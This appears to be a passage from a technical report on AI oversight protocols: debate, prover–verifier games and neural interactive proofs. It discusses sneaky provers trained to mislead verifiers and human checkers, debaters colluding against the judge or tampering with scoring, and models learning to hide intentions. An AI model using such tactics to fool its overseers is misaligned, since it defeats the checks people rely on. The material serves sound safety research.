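The earlier paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making Alice show all her work. In its protocol, doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs far less. If every human judgment has a definite answer, the protocol has three steps.

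1. Alice writes out the full record of a computation with T steps, including any human judgments it relies on.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only the entries that this step depends on and checks it, using at most one human judgment.

Alice has to finish the record before Bob names a step. If the result is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. Alice could not use the interval trick, because she would have to write out a search through about 10³⁰⁰ numbers.

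A second version avoids the long record. Alice says what state the computation should be in halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this with that half. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 exchanges. Each halfway state must be short because the judge checks its form.

Human judgments are often uncertain. If three quarters of reviewers would say that a medical study has a serious flaw, the record has to reflect this uncertainty. If Alice could pick the outcome of each judgment, she could make a long series of individually plausible choices that lead to a very unlikely result. The protocol therefore handles each judgment as follows.

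1. Alice states the probability of a "yes", say 0.75.
2. The debaters each contribute a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the record says "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate here if he thinks the probability is wrong. The judge then polls human raters, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to 0.75.

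If either debater draws a truly random number, the sum is random too. Alice must state the probability before she learns the sum. Otherwise, if the sum were 0.755, she could raise her estimate from 0.75 to 0.76 to get a "yes", and the small change would be hard to detect.

For a given K, the number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. K measures how strongly small shifts in human opinion can affect the final result. With K = 1, shifting every probability by up to one percentage point moves the final probability by less than one point. Even then, the paper's formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step, because the judge must detect differences as small as 1/600. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, so practical versions may need far fewer. For some computations K also grows with the number of steps,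 and the advantage can disappear.

Producing the full record is the larger practical burden. The 2025 paper points out that for a long computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Stating the doubts before the choice

Prover-estimator debate brings back short, branching arguments. Alice is the prover. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only states how likely each claim is to be true.

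1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or no, and Alice earns a small amount if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states his probabilities for all the subclaims together, including how they depend on one another.
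4. A second trusted draw uses these probabilities to mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim above them would then be true. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she didn't.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with it.
6. At the lowest level, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence.

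Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice has to name the direction before the draw in step 4, because otherwise she could collect a reward for luck alone.

Bob must give his probabilities in step 3 before Alice picks a subclaim in step 5. Suppose a true claim depends on nine true subclaims, and a dishonest Bob gives the main claim a probability of only 50%. If Alice picked a subclaim first, he could call that one certain and put his doubts on the other eight, which nobody would examine. When he has to commit to all nine first, his doubts must add up to at least 50 percentage points, or step 4 will tend to expose the mismatch. He must then assign more than 5 points of doubt to at least one subclaim, which Alice can pick. Alice likewise had to commit first in the prime-counting debate, so that she couldn't move her error away from the part Bob chose to check.

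A dishonest Alice gains little from being able to choose. In the example with ten intervals, Bob knows that one contains a factor, but neither he nor Alice knows which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob always exists for a fixed Alice. They start with an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability. Whenever a strategy like Alice's can distinguish the estimates from the true answers, they adjust the estimates to remove that difference, and they show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. The procedure limits how much computation Bob needs, although nobody could run it directly because it uses the true answers.

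### The stability condition

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is too delicate. Suppose her proof has nine steps that all have to be right. A dishonest Bob can say that one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, and so give each step an 8/9 probability of being right. He is then off by only 1/9 on any step Alice picks. If each step has nine parts, he can do the same again and be off by only 1/81 on any part.

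The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another. This must hold at every level the debate might visit.

For the nine-step proof, ρ is 9, because a single error that is equally likely to fall on any step always overturns the conclusion. Suppose Alice claims instead that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is only 3. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim, as this report does.

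Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so when Bob's error is exposed, Alice gains more than she lost at earlier levels. With d levels, an honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. A prover that is right in a fraction f of cases earns at most f/ρ^(d+1) plus a margin η, which shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. For ρ = 3 and five levels, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/729, while one that is right half the time earns at most 1/1,458 plus η. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal is roughly proportional to ρ^d, which is 243 in this example. With nine subclaims per level, a critic who picked subclaims at random would need about 59,000 debates to catch a single flaw.

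The bound on Bob's computing power is much less encouraging. It contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. For q = 9, this factor is about 134 million. With five levels and a margin of 1/729, the bound exceeds 10¹⁶ queries to Alice, ignoring constant factors and the length of the question. This is a proven upper limit, and a trained estimator may do well with far fewer queries, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

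The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it less useful but not less safe, because an honest Bob can win against false claims on average whether or not the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker and debating claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### If neither debater tells the truth

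An interactive proof with one prover is sound against every strategy of that prover, whereas debate only guarantees that an honest debater beats a dishonest one. If Alice wrongly claims 19 primes and Bob agrees, or deliberately picks the half with the correct count, the judge never sees the error. Kol and Raz explicitly assume that one of the two provers follows the protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that this assumption may be unrealistic for AI models, as may the assumptions that the two provers have equal abilities and the right incentives to debate.

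Irving and colleagues reply that debaters need not be truthful at the start, because training should make them so. Nobody tells either debater to defend a lie, and both can give the same answer. A debater wins by exposing its opponent's false statements, so lying is a losing strategy as long as it is harder than refuting a lie. They regard the claim that lying is harder as an empirical one, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Developers can make the debaters equally strong by using the same model for both.

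Two copies of the same model are likely to share mistaken beliefs that neither will challenge. Equal strength also isn't enough when lying is easier than refuting, as the interval argument shows. The two newer protocols answer that part of the objection better. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater that can carry out the computation and predict human judgments beats an opponent of any strength. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to be somewhat stronger than the prover.

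The debaters might also cooperate against the judge, a risk that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation of its debate experiments. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, neither should benefit from helping the other. Irving and colleagues therefore advise against rewarding both debaters when they appear honest, since they could then agree on a consistent lie. But the incentive not to cooperate disappears if the models pursue something other than the score of the current debate, or if one of them can tamper with the scoring.

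Training may also fail to produce the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. The theorem on prover-estimator debate also assumes that, in training, the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best reply.

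## Who commits first in training: one-message prover–verifier games

The theorem on prover-estimator debate depends on which model commits to its strategy first during training. The same question arises in a simpler setting, where one prover sends one message to a verifier that has to learn its own test. In most of the earlier protocols, a person designs the verifier's checks, but nobody knows how to write such checks for most of what people ask language models. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, letting two neural networks develop the checks by playing against each other.

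The prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends one message. The verifier reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards the verifier for accuracy and the prover for moving the verifier towards yes, even if the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both players want the same result, so the prover has a reason to send useful evidence. When the correct answer is no, the prover tries to deceive the verifier, so the verifier has to learn to resist misleading messages.

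If training succeeds, the verifier is complete and sound, with no chance of error in either direction.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A strategy in this game is a full set of network weights, so it determines what a player does on every problem. At an equilibrium, neither player has a reason to change its strategy.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. This suits players that choose simultaneously. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, fixes its strategy first, anticipating that the other will pick its best reply. A game is verifier-leading if the verifier fixes its strategy first.

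The definition of soundness uses the same order, fixing a verifier first and then covering every possible prover. A verifier can commit to its strategy first without revealing its challenge because it flips its coins later, as in Freivalds' check.

### Eight possible orders

Anil and colleagues also vary when the players learn the instance, meaning the problem and its correct answer. This gives eight orders. For each, they ask whether a complete and sound pair of strategies is always an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound. They assume the verifier has at least one perfect rule available.

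| Order | Complete and sound pairs are equilibria | Equilibria are complete and sound | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing |
| verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| both players at once, then instance | yes | not always | the players may ignore each other |
| prover, verifier, instance | not always | not always | the prover withholds information |
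| the four orders in which the verifier sees the instance before choosing | not always | not always | the verifier memorizes the answer |

In the last row, the verifier can choose weights that always output the answer it has just seen, so it makes no mistake on that problem but learns nothing about checking the next one.

The failure when the prover commits first is less obvious, but Anil and colleagues prove it with a small game. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover always argues for 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either send the input or always send a blank. It cannot send 1 when the input is 0, just as a false claim has no valid proof.

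The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to 1. To keep the loss finite, suppose this probability is always between 1% and 99%. The table gives the prover's average loss in bits, where lower is better for the prover.

| | Prover sends the input | Prover sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Prover chooses first, verifier adapts | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Verifier has already fixed a rule that trusts only message 1 | 3.33 | 6.64 |

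If the prover leads and sends the input, the verifier learns to read it and gives 1 a probability of only 1% whenever the input is 0. Because the prover's loss is logarithmic, its loss on those inputs is very large. If the prover sends blanks, the verifier can only give 1 a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is always one bit. The prover therefore chooses to reveal nothing, and the verifier does no better than chance. The average probability of 1 is 50% in both cases, so the prover prefers blanks because of the shape of the loss.

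If the verifier has already fixed its rule, it no longer responds to a blank message with a 50% guess, and the prover does best by sending the proof whenever it has one. More generally, when the verifier commits first, it loses if its rule accepts any false message, because the prover will exploit it. It also loses if its rule rejects every message for some true claim. A perfect rule avoids both losses, so the verifier chooses one.

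When both players choose their strategies at once, a complete and sound pair is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier ignores all messages. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because blank messages give the verifier no information and proofs have no effect on a verifier that ignores them.

Gradient descent can still avoid this bad equilibrium. For a version of the game with more blank messages, Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous training reaches the good protocol if the prover starts out using every permitted message and the verifier learns faster than the prover. Message 1 is then reliable evidence from the beginning, so the verifier learns to trust it and the prover begins to send it more often. If the prover learns faster, gradient descent ends with the prover sending blank messages.

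### Two tasks and a stress test

Calculating how a follower will respond to each small change in the leader's weights takes a lot of compute. Anil and colleagues therefore trained the two networks in alternation, which targets a Nash equilibrium, and then tested whether the result would also hold if the verifier committed first. They froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. In a second attack, they dropped the prover network and adjusted the message directly to make the verifier accept.

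The first task was the message game with 16 possible messages. In the second, FindThePlus, each 10 × 10 image contained a single plus sign, three pixels wide, in one of two colors. The prover's goal was to convince the verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image and relied on the prover for the location. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

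They also trained verifiers with fully cooperative provers, which always wanted the verifier to give the correct answer.

| Share of false claims rejected | Trained against an adversarial prover | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Message game, either attack | 100% | 0% |
| FindThePlus, prover trained further | 100% | 0% |
| FindThePlus, messages adjusted directly | 99% | 0% |

All the verifiers accepted every true claim. (The paper's tables label these results "precision", but half the inputs were true claims, so a verifier that accepted all of them could not have a precision below 50%. The captions speak of specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the numbers.)

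A cooperative prover can solve the problem and send the answer in a private code. Training then doesn't teach the verifier to check the answer, because the prover never lies. The verifier can therefore be highly accurate in training and still accept every false claim from a dishonest prover.

The 99% figure is a best case. For FindThePlus, Anil and colleagues report the best of four training runs, at the point when the verifier did best against the attacks. They acknowledge that the verifier's performance kept fluctuating and that there may be false proofs that neither attack found.

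### When no perfect rule is available

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, object that the theorem in favor of verifier-leading games requires a deterministic rule that never makes a mistake. This excludes even Freivalds' check, since a wrong matrix can pass one random draw. They call a proof system valid if its completeness error (the highest probability of rejecting the honest prover on a true claim) and its soundness error add up to less than 1. They state in Proposition 7 that being a verifier-leading equilibrium of the one-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity under this looser definition.

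Their counterexample has four problems, numbered 0 to 3, and the correct answer is yes for the odd ones. The prover can choose among three strategies.

| Problem | Correct answer | Message under strategy A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The verifier chooses at random among three rules, with probabilities it sets in advance. The first rule accepts messages 1 and 2, the second accepts 0 and 1, and the third accepts every message.

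Suppose the verifier uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It then always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8. Strategy A always gets both true claims accepted, and none of the three strategies gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8. The errors are 0 and 5/8, so the system is valid. It is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance of success on problem 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by switching to B. A valid system allows an honest prover to pass up such opportunities to cheat, which an equilibrium rules out.

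For the other half of the proposition, Hammond and Adam-Day make problem 3 common and give each of the other problems a small probability a. They argue that the verifier then does better if the prover uses strategy C, and encourages this by accepting everything much of the time. They calculate that the errors in the resulting equilibrium add up to at least 1 when a is at most 2/9.

This calculation doesn't follow from the strategies as printed. Every rule accepts message 1, so a prover that uses A or B already always gets problem 3 accepted and has no reason to switch to C. The verifier then does best by using each of the first two rules half the time. Its errors are 0 and 1/2, so this equilibrium is valid, and the example shows only that equilibrium isn't necessary.

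Their concern doesn't depend on the example. The players' losses are averages over problems, so a verifier may do badly on rare problems to do well on common ones. But validity depends on the worst problem, which is why their own multi-round game uses worst-case losses.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the game on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems, and wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a person could check them.

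Rewarding a model only for correct final answers made its solutions harder to check. They grew longer, as the model solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

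A single model plays two provers, one helpful and one sneaky, depending on its prompt. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. Each round of training has three steps.

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
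2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier, then return both models to their initial weights.

The verifier thus commits first in each round, and the next round's verifier learns from the attacks that worked. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness when the prover can be any deterministic function. They point out that language models don't meet this assumption and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

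The reward that followed the theorem more closely worked less well. It put being correct or incorrect, as the prover's role required, ahead of convincing the verifier. Under this reward, the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool successive verifiers did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Their preferred reward penalized every solution that scored below average, even if it was correct or incorrect as the role required.

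With that reward, verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack them. After the first round, none of these provers managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier that had one hundredth of the prover's training compute. Two of the three could still fool a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

The gap in ability between prover and verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, probably because it was too weak to check the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both results.

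The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the initial model's and much more often correct. But the prover still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the two accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

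People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. If it holds, the training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a model better at misleading people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn of this danger in prover–verifier games generally.

### Fixing the answer before writing the proof

In the ordinary game, one model chooses an answer and defends it in the same text. A model that can solve a hard problem only through messy reasoning may have to give up accuracy to stay readable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the first model's reasoning as a clear proof. They also worried that training a model's own reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions.

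Kim and Lee built such a system, the decoupled prover–verifier game, in February 2026.

1. Training rewards a solver only for correct answers, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. A faithful translator reads the solver's solution and writes a version for the verifier with the same final answer.
3. A sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, writes a convincing argument for a wrong one.
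4. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The solver commits to an answer, and the faithful translator is supposed to present that answer even if another would be easier to defend. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator still has to present it, and a sound verifier rejects it.

Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here concerns only correct solutions, so the solver can make mistakes without violating it. The proof assumes that the verifier could classify solutions perfectly, which is in doubt when a small model checks a larger one.

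They tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. But a translator that copied the answer and added a worthless argument would score just as well on this measure. The evidence that the proofs became easier to check is much weaker. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first. The faithful translator's outputs generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

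The comparison with the ordinary game may also exaggerate the benefit of decoupling. The prover in that game had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before writing its proof.

### A verifier that cannot ask a question

In all these games, the prover sends one message and then the verifier decides. The verifier can still flip coins after the message arrives, as Arthur does in an MA game, so it could in principle learn Freivalds' check. But it can't send the prover a challenge, so it can't run the private-coin protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, in which the prover has to respond to a shuffled graph from the verifier.

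Hammond and Adam-Day give a similar example with isomorphic graphs. A verifier could pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other, but in the one-message game it has no turn to ask. They place that game at NP under its original restriction to rules that never err, and their many-round version at PSPACE.

The language-model verifiers in Kirchner et al. and in Kim and Lee don't use fresh randomness either. Each calculates a fixed score from the problem and the solution, like a version of Freivalds' check that always uses the same vector. Once a prover finds a false solution with a high score, that solution will pass every time the verifier runs. The researchers have to retrain the verifier on the new attack, and the prover can then search for another.

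## Learning a protocol of several rounds: neural interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day extended the one-message game to longer conversations so that the verifier could ask questions. They presented this work in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In what they call a neural interactive proof, both parties are neural networks. The verifier learns from problems with known answers, and it must learn both what to ask and how to judge the replies.

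### Channels, schedules and losses

Hammond and Adam-Day describe every protocol as a game with the same components. A channel is a group of agents, and an agent sees only the messages in its own channels. A schedule determines who may speak in each channel at each step. Each agent has a loss, a number it is trained to minimize. The game ends when a verifier gives its verdict.

A designer can change the turn order by editing the schedule. In the basic protocol, nip, a prover and a verifier take turns in one channel. The designer can make two debaters speak simultaneously by scheduling both for the same step. The designer can also let the verifier question two provers separately by giving each prover its own channel.

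The verifier that makes the decision must do best when it gives the correct answer, and it must be unable to find that answer without help. Any prover could find it, but the provers' interests conflict at least partly with the verifier's.

The table compares the protocols. The turn counts include the verdict, and the complexity classes assume provers with unlimited computing power and a fast verifier program that can flip coins.

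| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Turns | Class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game (adp) | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier (mac) | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| nip | 1 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | many | NEXP | no |
| zk-nip | 1 | 3 | many | PSPACE | yes |
| zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | many | NEXP | yes |

In the Merlin–Arthur classifier, proposed by Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues, either a helpful or an unhelpful prover sends one feature of the input. The verifier doesn't know which of them sent it and may answer "not sure".

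The two provers in mnip are on the same side, unlike debaters. They can agree on a plan beforehand and share random numbers, but they can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can check one prover's answers against the other's.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the answer. To train for this, Hammond and Adam-Day add two more verifiers. One tries to extract extra information from the prover. The other, called a simulator, tries to produce the same conversations from the problem and its answer alone. If the simulator succeeds, a weak agent could have generated the prover's messages itself. The prover's loss therefore includes the difference between real and simulated conversations. Proving the claim has to take priority, because a prover could avoid leaking information by sending the same message every time, which wouldn't prove the claim.

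Such a prover could answer questions without helping a rival copy the model. Hammond and Adam-Day also imagine AI services that query one another without passing on private information or dangerous abilities.

### When an equilibrium is a valid proof system

For a given prover and verifier in nip, let c be the highest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects. Let s be the highest probability, over all false claims, that it accepts. The losses are

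verifier: c + s
prover: c − s.

The players' interests conflict only over false claims, as in the one-message game. But c and s are worst-case values, so doing well on common problems no longer makes up for failures on rare ones.

In Theorem 8, Hammond and Adam-Day state that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of nip. They prove a similar result for mnip. For zk-nip, they prove that such an equilibrium is a valid zero-knowledge proof system, but not the converse.

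The approximation is loose, since the verifier's strategy qualifies if its loss stays below 1 against every prover whose strategy is close to a best reply. Valid proof systems can also have errors almost that large. A verifier that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones 90% of the time would qualify. It would have to repeat the protocol 132 times, with fresh random choices, to push its soundness error below one in a million. The theorem turns the search for a proof system into a search for an equilibrium, but doesn't provide a way to find one.

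### Estimating the worst case

The first difficulty in finding an equilibrium is that the losses depend on the worst problem, while training uses a sample of problems. If a verifier fails on one problem in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including a failure.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimizing the average error on a large enough sample can also limit the worst-case error if the problems are regular enough. In their example, similar inputs must produce similar errors, every region of inputs must have some chance of appearing, and failures almost as bad as the worst must not be too rare. If the inputs form 1,000 groups of similar problems and the rarest group has a probability of one in 10,000, then by the formula in their proof, about 115,000 examples give a 99% chance of covering every group.

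Computer programs don't behave this smoothly. In the code experiment described below, the median bug took seven edits to insert. Two programs can therefore be nearly identical even though one is correct and the other has a bug, and a verifier that gives both the same verdict will be wrong about one.

Another option is to add an adversary, a third player that looks for the true claim the verifier is most likely to reject and the false claim it is most likely to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this game has matching equilibria. But the adversary must know which claims are true and be able to produce any possible problem.

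### Training against a prover that adapts

The second difficulty is making the verifier lead. Ordinary gradient descent updates each network as if the other stayed fixed, but the leader's update has to account for how the follower will respond. In one method with a convergence guarantee, the prover learns much faster than the verifier, and the verifier's update includes a correction for the prover's response.

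Calculating this correction requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each of the prover's parameters. For a prover with a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with a simple step size, but it may never converge. Combining it with a related method leads to stable points, but only if it starts near one.

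Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use any of these methods or the adversary in their experiments. They therefore compared protocols under ordinary training and didn't test whether training can reach the equilibria in the theorem. In their conference slides, they acknowledged that training algorithms still needed much improvement.

### If the verifier stops choosing at random

A verifier that chooses its questions by a fixed rule also loses the benefit of many rounds. The prover can use the rule to work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation. The verifier could then check this transcript as a single message, so the protocol can prove only claims in NP.

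Random questions also add power only if the verifier has some chance of accepting a false claim. If no sequence of coin flips could lead it to accept one, the prover could choose the flips itself and send the finished conversation, which again puts the problem in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day use these facts to explain why the one-message game is weak under its original restrictions, but the facts apply equally to a trained verifier in a longer game.

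Training can easily remove the verifier's randomness, because it reinforces whichever questions worked before. A prover that learns quickly would exploit predictable questions, which would push the verifier to vary them again. If the prover learns slowly, training may not penalize predictable questions. In their graph experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day gave the agents a small reward for keeping their choices random. An operator can also remove a language model's randomness after training by having it always pick the most likely next token.

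### The graph experiment

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the protocols on 10,000 pairs of random graphs, each with about ten vertices. Half the pairs were isomorphic, and the verifier had to decide which. (The claim to prove is the opposite of the one in the 1986 private-coin protocol.)

The networks' graph layers describe each vertex by its surroundings, up to two steps away for the verifier and five for the prover. By the proportions in the paper's appendix, two steps distinguished only 30% of the non-isomorphic pairs. A verifier limited to two steps could classify at most 65% of all pairs correctly, by answering "isomorphic" whenever it found no difference.

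The verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for its match in the other, but one such question isn't always enough. For example, one graph might be a ring of six vertices and the other two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so the prover can always answer the first question convincingly. But if the verifier asks about three consecutive vertices of the ring, 1, 2 and 3, the prover has to name the three corners of one triangle to keep the neighbours matched. The corners matched to 1 and 3 are then joined by an edge, while 1 and 3 are not, so the verifier can reject.

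With nip, the verifiers learned to "near-perfectly classify valid instances". The other protocols (the one-message game, debate and mnip) brought no improvement. The one-message game allows no questions, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the questioning method is harder to learn with two provers.

The renaming of the vertices is a short proof, so the advantage over the one-message game doesn't come from the difference between NP and PSPACE. But each message in this experiment was a pair of vertices, too short to hold the whole renaming. With longer messages, the one-message game might have worked just as well.

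Interaction helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover. Interaction also needed enough data, because accuracy rose abruptly once the data set reached 10,000 pairs. In zk-nip, giving the leak more weight in the prover's loss generally made the real and simulated conversations more similar.

### The code experiment

The second experiment used programming problems from APPS, a public collection that includes human-written solutions and test cases. For each of 4,877 problems, Hammond and Adam-Day took one working Python solution and asked GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle bug into a second one. The altered program had to be valid Python but fail at least one test. The verifier saw a problem and one program, and was told there was a 50% chance of a bug.

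The provers were GPT-4o and the verifiers were GPT-4o-mini. Both are OpenAI models from 2024 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026. In nip, the prover argued for accepting every program, whether or not it worked. The verifier asked one question at a time, up to a limit. Neither side could write more than 150 words per message.

Training took eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the agents played the game, and the researchers kept the conversations that earned a reward. They then fine-tuned the original models on all the conversations kept so far.

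All the protocols did better than a verifier trained to judge programs on its own. Nip and mnip gained the most, around 11%. Even before training, GPT-4o-mini judged programs at every level of difficulty more accurately when it could question the prover.

To look for persistent failures, the researchers ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had significantly fewer of these than the verifier working alone, and mnip had the fewest.

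This is a weaker measure than soundness error, because the verifier faced only the prover from training and not the best possible attacker. It also favors inconsistent verifiers. One that flipped a coin would be right only half the time, yet it would be wrong all ten times in only about one case in a thousand. A majority vote can improve a verifier that is usually right but inconsistent, but it can't correct a mistake the verifier always makes.

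The verifier trained alone became consistent in this way, and was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most programs. Under the interactive protocols, the verifier's accuracy on individual programs remained more spread out.

### Why debate rejected too many programs

Debate performed worse than nip because the verifier rejected too many working programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the debater arguing for rejection has an easier job because it only has to claim that one line has a bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training made this bias worse because the researchers kept only the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. When a verifier rejects nearly everything, most of its correct verdicts are rejections, so the next round of training contained even more of them.

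They corrected this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of the training conversations at first, then reducing that share to zero. Every protocol then had fewer persistent failures, and the improvement was especially large for debate.

The correction also makes the gain of around 11% less impressive, because it greatly raised the average accuracy of the verifier working alone but had only a small effect on the interactive protocols. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from how the baseline was trained.

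### Open tests and later work

Hammond and Adam-Day did not compare simultaneous messages with alternating messages in debates, or let provers choose which side to defend. They tested two tasks, and did not train the language models with reinforcement learning or apply the training methods meant to make the verifier lead. They warn against treating the present methods as a guarantee of safety.

Later work addresses parts of these problems. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that, on most problems, accept no false chain of reasoning, though they may sometimes reject a correct one. The verifier checks a finished argument without exchanging messages with the prover.

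*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a longer exchange in which a model proposes one reasoning step at a time and a learned verifier accepts or rejects it. The model can adapt its next step to earlier verdicts, so a mistake by the verifier can change everything that follows. The paper bounds how many problems and correct labels are needed to learn a reliable verifier. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time. Without checks, about one in a thousand of its solutions is correct. If a reliable verifier rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, it needs about 20 attempts at individual steps to get all ten right.

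*Trust but Verify* uses language models without further training and has them question each other over several rounds. The method did well on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the answers. In September 2026, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* still described prover–verifier games as mainly a way to train models to give answers that are easier to check.

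### Self-proving models: only the prover learns

Amit and colleagues avoid relying on a badly trained verifier by having a person write the verifier and prove that it is sound. Only the prover learns, so if training fails, the prover may be unable to prove correct answers, but the verifier will not accept more wrong ones. They call a model that answers a question and then proves its answer a self-proving model.

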